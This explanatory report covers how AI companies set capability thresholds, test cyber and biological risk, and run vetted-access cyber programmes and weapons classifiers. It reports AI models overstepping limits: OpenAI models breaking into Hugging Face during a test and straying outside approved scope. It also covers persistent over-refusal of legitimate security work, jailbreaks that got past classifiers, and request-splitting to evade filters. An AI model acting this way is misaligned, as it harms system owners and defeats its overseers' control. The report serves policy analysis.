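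The companies also measure their models differently. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its six members cite in connection with cyber risk, though it says the list is incomplete. Seven of the nine are cited by only one member each. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta all cite Cybench, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cite SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in software. The Forum has not settled what combination of results shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

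Biology has received less of this treatment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a short brief from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus on one core threshold. But of the five technical reports on the Forum's *Publications* page, only the cyber report is devoted to a single type of danger.

OpenAI has since suggested a different common measure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on capability limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories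 and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity also measures general ability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they hack.

### What cyber tests show

The most common test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. Scores can rise quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

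A high score may still overstate the danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the tester tells the model exactly what to look for, and that the solutions to some exercises may have been in the model's training data. A low score can also be misleading, because testers give models different hacking tools and instructions, and a model may fail with one set and succeed with another.

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to find its own way from one machine to the next, come closer to a real attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute has one that models a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Even that success rate is impressive, because a model has many chances to fail over 32 steps. If the steps were equally hard and independent,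 a model that succeeded at each one 90% of the time would finish only about 3% of its attempts, and it would need to succeed about 96% of the time to finish 30%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can retry some of them.

The main weakness of such ranges, according to the Forum, is that nobody defends the network. A real security team might notice the intrusion partway through and disconnect the machine. Success on a range is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack on its own, but weaker evidence that it could do so against a well-defended company.

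In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its threshold for a Critical rating. The company wrote that, given suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the individual steps. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

The announcement matches the first of the two alternative conditions in OpenAI's threshold, which concerns finding and exploiting zero-days. But the formal text requires exploits "of all severity levels" in critical systems, and OpenAI's plainer summary omits both details, so its readers cannot tell how strictly OpenAI applied them. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, chose the tests and interpreted the results, although it planned to have government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model. The rating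 burdened OpenAI by requiring stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. This makes it less likely that the company exaggerated, although warning about a model's power can also help promote the model.

### What biology tests show

Testing for biological uplift is harder, since no responsible tester can ask a volunteer to make a weapon. Many tests therefore consist of questions for the model, but a model can answer questions about laboratory work without being much help to a beginner in the laboratory. A controlled trial measures that help directly by comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

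The research group Active Site ran such a trial in mid-2025 with 153 novices. It randomly assigned them to work with AI models or with the internet alone, and gave them harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

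The trial was too small to establish that AI gave no uplift. About four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, compared with about five of the 76 in the internet group, so two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six points in favour of the AI group. A six-point difference would mean that AI nearly doubled the success rate. The results make a very large effect unlikely for novices using models from mid-2025, but they provide little evidence about the more capable models that companies released in 2026.

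In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had reached CB-1, its threshold for known types of weapon, but not CB-2, its threshold for new types. This doesn't contradict the trial, because Anthropic was assessing newer models and a company can act on weaker evidence than a statistically significant laboratory result. The trial could not have informed the CB-2 verdict, because inventing a new weapon takes expertise. A relevant trial would compare experts with and without the model, but nobody could safely let them finish the work. The company therefore has to rely heavily on expert opinion and partial tests, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement about what "significantly" means.

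### When a company cannot rule a capability out

Tests can prove that a model has an ability more easily than they can prove that it doesn't. Finding a serious flaw in a well-protected system is strong evidence of hacking ability, but if a model fails, the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time. When companies cannot show that a model is below a threshold, they treat it as if it had crossed it, which is called a precautionary designation.

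Axios reports that OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models might soon pose a high biological risk, and that ChatGPT Agent received that rating at its release in July. By December, OpenAI was planning for every new model as though it could reach a High rating in cybersecurity.

It did the same with Astra, this time at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before from several days of internal evaluations and from expert assessments. It immediately began to isolate test environments, restrict access to networks and tools, and strengthen protection of the model's weights. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and used automated monitors to check the model's written reasoning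 for signs of risky behaviour. Further tests led to the definite rating 25 days later.

The argument for this approach is that acting too early does less harm than acting too late. If Astra had turned out not to be dangerous, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of work and some money. If OpenAI had waited for proof and the model had been dangerous, someone might have stolen the weights in the meantime, or the model might have attacked a real system during testing. This was a realistic concern, since other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

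Precaution has drawbacks beyond stricter filters refusing legitimate requests. If a developer rates every new model High as a precaution, outsiders cannot tell which of them are dangerous. Companies can also interpret "cannot rule out" differently, because each decides how hard to look and how much doubt to tolerate. Given the same inconclusive result, one company could invoke precaution and another could report that it had found no clear evidence of danger.

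### Judging the safeguards and deciding on release

A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold if it decides that the model's safeguards are good enough. Frontier Model Forum members describe this test in similarly loose terms. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" the potential harm, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. None of these phrases specifies how much risk may remain.

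The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again as close to release as possible. Comparing the first two rounds shows how well the safeguards work against the testers' own attacks. Real attackers may be more inventive. For example, they can split a malicious request into innocent-looking parts, or spread those parts across several accounts, which a filter that examines one request at a time may miss.

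At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Since the Hugging Face attack, the company has added more checkpoints. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it is released to outside customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group may not review every one.

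OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical, the company's highest danger rating. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI had strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions and limited the full cyber capabilities to selected users. The Critical rating therefore led OpenAI to restrict the product and tighten security rather than withhold the model. By contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn because of its unreliable behaviour.

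### Grading the frameworks

In their December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues measured how much these policies really commit companies to. They work mostly at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- identifying risks, including ones nobody has yet listed
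- analysing risks, which includes setting thresholds and stating how much risk is acceptable
- treating risks with safeguards and security
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision

Each company received a score on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". At least two additional researchers reviewed every score. The table shows the results for the six companies compared above, the median for all 12, and the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

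| | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

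Of the other six companies, G42 scored 24%, Microsoft 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational benchmark, made up of practices that the nuclear power and aviation industries had decades to develop. The combined score of 54% is a fairer standard because it includes only commitments that at least one AI company has already made. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. For instance, seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

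Risk analysis is the weakest area even when the companies' best practices are combined. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that never states an acceptable level of risk has nothing to calibrate its thresholds against, which makes words like "material" and "sufficiently" hard to define precisely.

The study graded companies' written policies, but a company can ignore a detailed policy or set a precise threshold far too high. This focus explains why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' research and practice, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The graders were also not fully independent, because SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. Anthropic's leading score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since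 replaced.

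## Vetted access to cyber capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI both spent 2026 building programmes that give some customers access to hacking capabilities they withhold from the general public. These programmes check a customer's identity and purpose, then loosen the model's limits for that customer.

OpenAI began offering vetted access in February through Trusted Access for Cyber. It verified individuals automatically so that its safeguards would interrupt their security work less often, and it offered more permissive models to a few organisations. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explained that the company rerouted some requests from users outside the programme away from GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest coding model at the time, and that affected users could regain access by joining.

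Anthropic began by choosing which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain such software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release the preview to everyone, because it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

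A week later, OpenAI announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for security work, for customers in its highest tiers.

The two approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, and the company ran a separate scheme that loosened the limits on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it merged Glasswing and this scheme into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. OpenAI had already split its programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers in August. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity,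 to selected customers in the Red tier.

Google also limited initial access to a frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. A limited first release gives a company more time, but it must still decide which customers should have looser limits once everyone else has the model. Google is also a customer itself, as one of Glasswing's original partners.

### One customer's path through a programme

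Security staff at a hospital, for example, can already use Claude through Anthropic's developer console to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. But if they ask it to prove that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the hospital's patient records system, a classifier blocks the request.

The hospital can then apply for Defense Access, the lowest of the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An administrator submits one application for the whole organisation, giving its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also verifies their own identity and describes the team's work. An independent researcher would instead present a physical government photo ID and might have to take a live selfie.

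The hospital must also attest that staff log in with a second factor as well as a password, and that it replaces its API keys, the credentials that let software call the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, staff will need a login method that resists phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Approval takes effect only after the administrator assigns it to a workspace and adds the right people. The staff can then investigate break-ins, take malware apart and test whether flaws are real, but only for the hospital. A security firm doing this work for clients would need separate approval for each service.

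If the hospital also wants to stage mock attacks on its network, it needs Red Team Access, which Anthropic gives only to organisations. The hospital must show that it has a serious security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a bug bounty that has paid outsiders for at least 12 months. It must name the testing team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, and provide evidence of the testers' skill. Because it operates critical infrastructure, it must also show its listing in a sector registry.

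The hospital's testers need company accounts, devices the hospital controls and background checks, and no more than 75 people can have access. Anthropic aims to make this decision within two weeks but warns that high demand is causing delays. Meanwhile, the hospital can use Defense Access if it qualifies.

Monitoring starts once the staff begin work. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Automated systems flag possible misuse, and people review the flags. Some customers are exempt from data retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

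Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The hospital can also lose access by accident, because if it exceeds the Red Team tier's user limit, every workspace is cut off until it removes the extra users. Anthropic's software can enforce that limit and key expiry, but the company relies on the hospital's attestation for background checks.

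### What each tier unlocks

The table compares the two companies' tiers as of late November and early December 2026, based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides for customers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | Models with looser limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are exploitable | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
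| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Also authorised mock attacks and exploit development | Same models |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Also high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and flight operations | Same models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting flaws and checking patches | Some general models, including GPT-6 Sol, but not GPT-6 Astra |
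| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Also authorised mock attacks and exploit development | More general models, including Astra, and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Anthropic gives every tier its strongest models and varies how much cyber work they will do. OpenAI also varies the models by tier. A customer in OpenAI's Blue tier can use Astra, but with the same cyber limits as any other user. OpenAI says it is working to change this.

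Anthropic tested its tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyberattack, making five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt for a user outside the programme. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

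That last result matches the model's success rate with no safeguards, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) puts at 67.6%. Anthropic sees the test as reason to be confident that it can share these skills safely. The test shows that the filters distinguish between tiers, but also that, for attacks like these, little besides vetting and monitoring would prevent a dishonest Red Team customer from using the model's full ability. Even for Red Team customers, Anthropic blocks the most destructive actions, such as deploying ransomware.

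The four successes under Defense Access also matter. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, a customer making ten attempts would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be quite different, because all four successes may have come from one easy challenge and Anthropic might notice the blocked attempts.

Removing a separate classifier may not be enough to unlock a capability, because the model's own training can also make it refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the classifiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0% under Daybreak Red. Blue therefore made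 almost no difference for these requests, but the test is weak evidence about malware analysis and the other defensive tasks that Blue is meant for.

### Rules that have converged, and rules that have not

No common standard requires the two companies to use the same criteria, but many of their rules are now alike. Both verify identity, separate defensive work from authorised attacks, and generally confine individuals to the lower tier. Both forbid customers from testing systems without permission and limit ordinary approval to a customer's internal work. Administrators must turn on the looser limits for particular people or projects. The rules probably converged because neither company can tell from a request alone whether the person asking owns the target.

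Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in how they judge applicants. Anthropic publishes a detailed list of acceptable evidence for Red Team Access. OpenAI describes broader factors, including the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A detailed list lets applicants predict the decision, but impostors can also use it to learn which documents to forge. OpenAI's broader factors give it more freedom to accept unusual but deserving applicants, but can also make its decisions less consistent.

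Anthropic said in October that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. It also considers whether an applicant's government could compel access. For Specialized Access, it reviews every new organisation together with the US government. Joint review brings in knowledge that a private company may lack, but also gives one government influence over which foreign banks and power companies can use the model to test their defences.

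The companies also have different rules on retaining customer data. Anthropic makes retention a default condition of its programme. OpenAI treats retention as separate from access, but customers that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API with zero retention must set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

### What defenders have found

In early results from Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers patched both. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten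 times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

By October, Anthropic claimed that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that it had found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software itself. Anthropic and its partners had rated more than 33,000 of these as high or critical severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the company believes the true impact is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some partners.

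That extrapolation is doubtful. ETV Bharat notes that the figures come from only 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. The partners that reported may also have been the ones with the most to report. More reassuringly, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic manually examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and agreed with the rating in 90.6% of cases, although the company was checking its own model.

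Finding flaws improves security only once someone fixes them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches, about 7% of the number of vulnerabilities in the October count. One patch can fix several flaws, so the share of flaws fixed may be higher. Even so, the gap suggests that models are finding flaws faster than people can fix them.

The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of Glasswing findings after five months and could not make its entries add up to the 421 fixes that Anthropic claimed. It suspected that Anthropic had used AI to help compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough. Anthropic had also updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, which made its dates misleading. VulnCheck still considered tools like Claude very valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

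OpenAI makes similar claims. It reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and that Google fixed one of them (CVE-2026-15903). For GPT-6 Cyber, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classified as high severity. It also lists working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including 588 previously unknown ones. The flaws that Google and Mozilla assessed are better evidence than the totals because the software's own developers could examine them.

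The model's low cost is another reason to restrict it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the Linux project at $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 for each of the 948 vulnerabilities, which would be a low price for defenders and for any criminal group that obtained the same model.

### Legitimate work that the models still refuse

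Security professionals have complained that the safeguards interfere with their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from several companies' frontier models. Even vetted customers had the problem. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for trusted researchers, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. OpenAI said researchers had complained of persistent refusals, and it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly in response.

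A defender may need a working exploit to show that a flaw matters, and an attacker would need one too. OpenAI used a published flaw in a widely used web framework to show how GPT-5.5 responds differently to vetted users. The ordinary version either flagged the chat or declined to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions of the framework. The version for vetted users built a vulnerable demonstration server and an exploit for it.

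A vetted customer who is still blocked has to work out whether the administrator forgot to switch on access, the task belongs to a higher tier, or the filter is wrong. OpenAI asks customers to send its support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have permitted work refused while it refines its filters. These delays matter most during a break-in, when a security team may have only hours to understand what the intruder has done.

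Anthropic's published test used simulated attacks and OpenAI's used advanced offensive requests, so a low completion rate in the lower tiers could mean that the safeguards worked as intended. Neither test measured how often the company's filters stop legitimate work. A more useful test would give experienced defenders a mix of ordinary tasks and count how many they could finish under each tier.

### Large firms first

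Glasswing favoured large organisations from the start. A good argument for this is that when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw in its operating system, the flaw no longer threatens the small firms that use it. Anthropic also included the Linux Foundation and let open-source maintainers apply. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced another $35 million in credits for open-source security.

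But large firms also write software that nobody else uses, and some of them sell security services in competition with smaller companies. A firm with early access to a better model can advertise better results. The legal technology company HaystackID complained that defenders outside Glasswing had to face the new threat without access to the tool. For the first weeks, partners also had to keep findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed its terms to let partners share vulnerabilities with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

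Anthropic's October tiers help small organisations that do defensive work, because even individuals can apply for Defense Access. Independent researchers cannot join the Red Team Access tier, however talented they are, but a small testing firm can qualify without a well-known accreditation if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work.

The original Glasswing partners, which Anthropic invited in April, keep a larger advantage. They move automatically into Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest blocks, and need no new approval for the models they already use. A newcomer has to show that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain what work it cannot do in the Red Team tier.

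Large companies also feature prominently in OpenAI's partner programme, which lets security companies build its cyber models into their products. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* names Accenture, IBM, PwC, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the members, alongside specialists such as SpecterOps. These firms may bring the models to thousands of customers that would never apply for access themselves, but those customers will have to buy the protection from the firms.

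### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

The risk that at least one account is stolen grows with the number of members. If each organisation had a 1% chance a year of losing control of an account, independent of the others and assumed here for illustration, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. Those are roughly Glasswing's sizes before and after its June expansion.

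Both companies have tightened login security in response to this kind of risk. To use Daybreak Blue, an individual needs a physical security key, a small device that thieves cannot copy with a fake login page. OpenAI turns off passwords and codes sent by email or text message. This makes accounts much harder to steal, but a researcher who loses every key and recovery code may never get the account back. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that API requests come from an approved internet address.

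Account security doesn't stop an approved employee from attacking a system without permission. Seat limits reduce the number of people who could do this, and background checks may exclude some of them. Beyond that, AI companies depend on spotting suspicious behaviour in the records. A careful insider could make an attack look like an ordinary test, particularly at a firm that tests many different networks.

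The model can also exceed its instructions even when everyone involved is honest. According to Business Standard, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running with reduced cyber refusals during a test. OpenAI has since tried to make its cyber models respect boundaries. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that, without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided services outside the approved scope in 99.93% of OpenAI's tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. That cuts failures from about one test in 18 to one in 1,400. Further instructions raised compliance to 100% in testing, but unless they work equally well in practice, a company running many thousands of tasks could still expect some failures.

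### Losing access

Rejected applicants to Anthropic's programme can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This helps someone who forgot a document, but it is a poor substitute for an appeal if the reviewer misunderstood the applicant's work, because the same company decides again under the same rules. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion and does not promise a notice period.

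Companies have a reason to want to suspend accounts without warning. If a criminal has stolen an account, a week's notice would give the criminal another week to use it. But a company could suspend a customer immediately, then give a reason and set a deadline for a second person to review the decision. A hospital that has built its incident response around a model needs some assurance that a mistaken flag will not leave it without help for long.

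Governments can also cut off access, even for customers who have followed every rule. Anthropic apologised to customers when Mythos 5 became unavailable, and later restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls and approved the change. Planned changes are easier to manage, as when OpenAI warned customers in November that it would remove an older cyber model from its API on 1 February 2027.

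### Do attackers have better tools?

Some researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA, again citing TechCrunch.

OpenAI replies that it wants to give trusted defenders frontier models before attackers can deploy similar capabilities on a large scale. It recommends starting with Blue, and teams that need to develop exploits can apply for Red. Anthropic makes a similar case for its tiers. NexPanamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish text of its October announcement, acknowledges that defenders need the most powerful tools but argues that generally available models need conservative safeguards to limit what attackers can do with them.

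Defenders can download the same open-weight models as attackers, so the complaint is too broad if it means that attackers have tools defenders cannot get. The restrictions deny defenders the advantage of a better model, and how much that matters depends on the task. A frontier model that reviews a company's own code without interruption is useful whatever its other limits. But if it refuses to show that a flaw is exploitable, a weaker model that does not refuse may be more useful.

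Independent researchers who develop exploits have the strongest complaint. They often report flaws that companies have missed, yet neither company normally offers individuals its higher tier. An in-house red team at a bank has a much weaker complaint, provided it gets through the queue. Loosening Blue's restrictions for everyone would help independent researchers, but it would also give more capability to anyone who steals or misuses a Blue account. A narrower remedy would be to open a route to the higher tier for individuals with a long public record of reporting flaws.

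### Proposals for common criteria

Customers that join both companies' programmes have to prove the same things twice. The security firm Escape announced on consecutive days that it had joined OpenAI's programme and Anthropic's. Separate programmes also leave a gap in enforcement, because a customer that one company removes for misuse can apply to the other.

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it invited other AI companies to help set standards and suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind. It did not propose detailed vetting rules for that body.

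In September 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, proposed a phased rollout. Phasing admits a small group before larger ones, which gives defenders a head start on repairs. It would work across companies only if they agreed on who belongs in the first group and what has to happen before the next one joins. A fixed delay is easy to check, but repairs may take longer than the delay. Waiting until maintainers have fixed the worst flaws would protect more people, though one slow maintainer could hold up access for everyone else.

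AI companies could base shared vetting criteria on existing credentials. Anthropic accepts accreditation from CREST, a body that certifies security testers, and membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams. If OpenAI and Google accepted the same evidence, a small firm could prepare one set of documents for all three. Gene synthesis companies have a similar task when they check who is ordering DNA.

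A credential only shows that someone met the requirements on the day of the check. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE in June argued that access without continuous compliance checks is "just a slower version of the same risk", and that anyone given access should have to meet a standard that others can verify. Continuous checks would need to cover whether members still protect their accounts and test only the systems they are allowed to. Frequent audits would cost a small firm proportionately more than a large one, so the rules would need to scale with each member's access.

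Sharing decisions about misuse would close the gap between programmes, but it would also make errors more harmful. At present, a researcher whom Anthropic wrongly removes can still try OpenAI. Under a shared list, one mistaken flag could exclude that researcher from every participating company's best models, so a common scheme would need a proper appeals process before it introduced a shared blacklist.

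## Screening for biological, chemical and nuclear risk

AI companies admit thousands of security professionals to their cyber programmes, but they loosen the limits on weapons-related biology, chemistry and nuclear physics for far fewer people. This is partly because almost any organisation with a computer network has a good reason to test it, while very few have a good reason to ask how to make a pathogen more contagious. A head start also helps defenders less against a pathogen, because they can't patch it as they would software, and a vaccine takes months or years to develop and distribute.

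Biological weapons also require physical material, which gives society a second place to intervene. A hacker can use a model's answer immediately, but someone who wants to build a pathogen from a design has to obtain DNA, often by buying it. Many DNA suppliers have been checking their orders since long before chatbots existed.

### Classifiers on public models

Anthropic trains its safeguard classifiers from a written list of what its models may and may not discuss. A language model turns the list into many examples of harmless and harmful conversations, and the classifiers learn to tell the two kinds apart. In the version Anthropic described in early 2025, one classifier read the user's request and another read the answer as the model wrote it, so it could stop the answer partway through.

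Anthropic tested a prototype of its classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The prototype raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and used 23.7% more computing power. But in a public contest that February, four human participants got past all eight levels of the prototype's defences. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version refused about 0.05% of real traffic and needed much less computing power.

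Even such a low rate can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million conversations are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It would block 95 dangerous conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 50 blocked conversations would be dangerous, so a company that banned every flagged user would mostly ban innocent people.

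The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If biologists sent 1% of all requests and all the wrongly blocked requests were theirs, they would lose 5% of their requests, 100 times the overall rate. It would be more useful to measure the rate of wrongful blocks among working biologists and chemists separately from the rate among people with everyday requests, such as help with an email.

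Protection also varies greatly between companies. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur et al., 2025), a study by the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, found very large differences in how often ten commercial models gave unsafe answers about these weapons.

### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons pose an unusual problem for an AI company. Much of the relevant information is classified, so the people who best understand which questions are dangerous can't explain all their reasons. The government, meanwhile, has no general right to read customers' private conversations.

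Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile, to screen conversations for nuclear risk. The NNSA supplied a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as those about nuclear power, medicine or arms control. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts. In August 2025 it reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%.

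A classifier can raise no false alarms in a small test and still raise them in use. If a test contained 150 harmless prompts, a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of such prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Real users also ask stranger questions than the ones a company writes for a test. But mistakes matter less in nuclear screening than in biological screening. Few people outside government need detailed help with nuclear weapons, so false alarms block little legitimate work, and a would-be builder whose request is missed still has to obtain uranium or plutonium.

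Anthropic said it would share the approach with the other members of the Frontier Model Forum. Each company would then not need to negotiate its own list of warning signs, but a developer in a country the US government distrusts probably could not expect the same help.

### Exemptions for scientists

A vaccine researcher may need answers that a public model will not give. OpenAI announced a special access programme for life scientists in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. OpenAI assesses an organisation's users, purpose and security before giving it a model that answers dual-use questions in more detail. The model still refuses requests about turning a pathogen into a weapon. Anthropic has also made exemptions from its biology safeguards for vetted customers with legitimate scientific uses.

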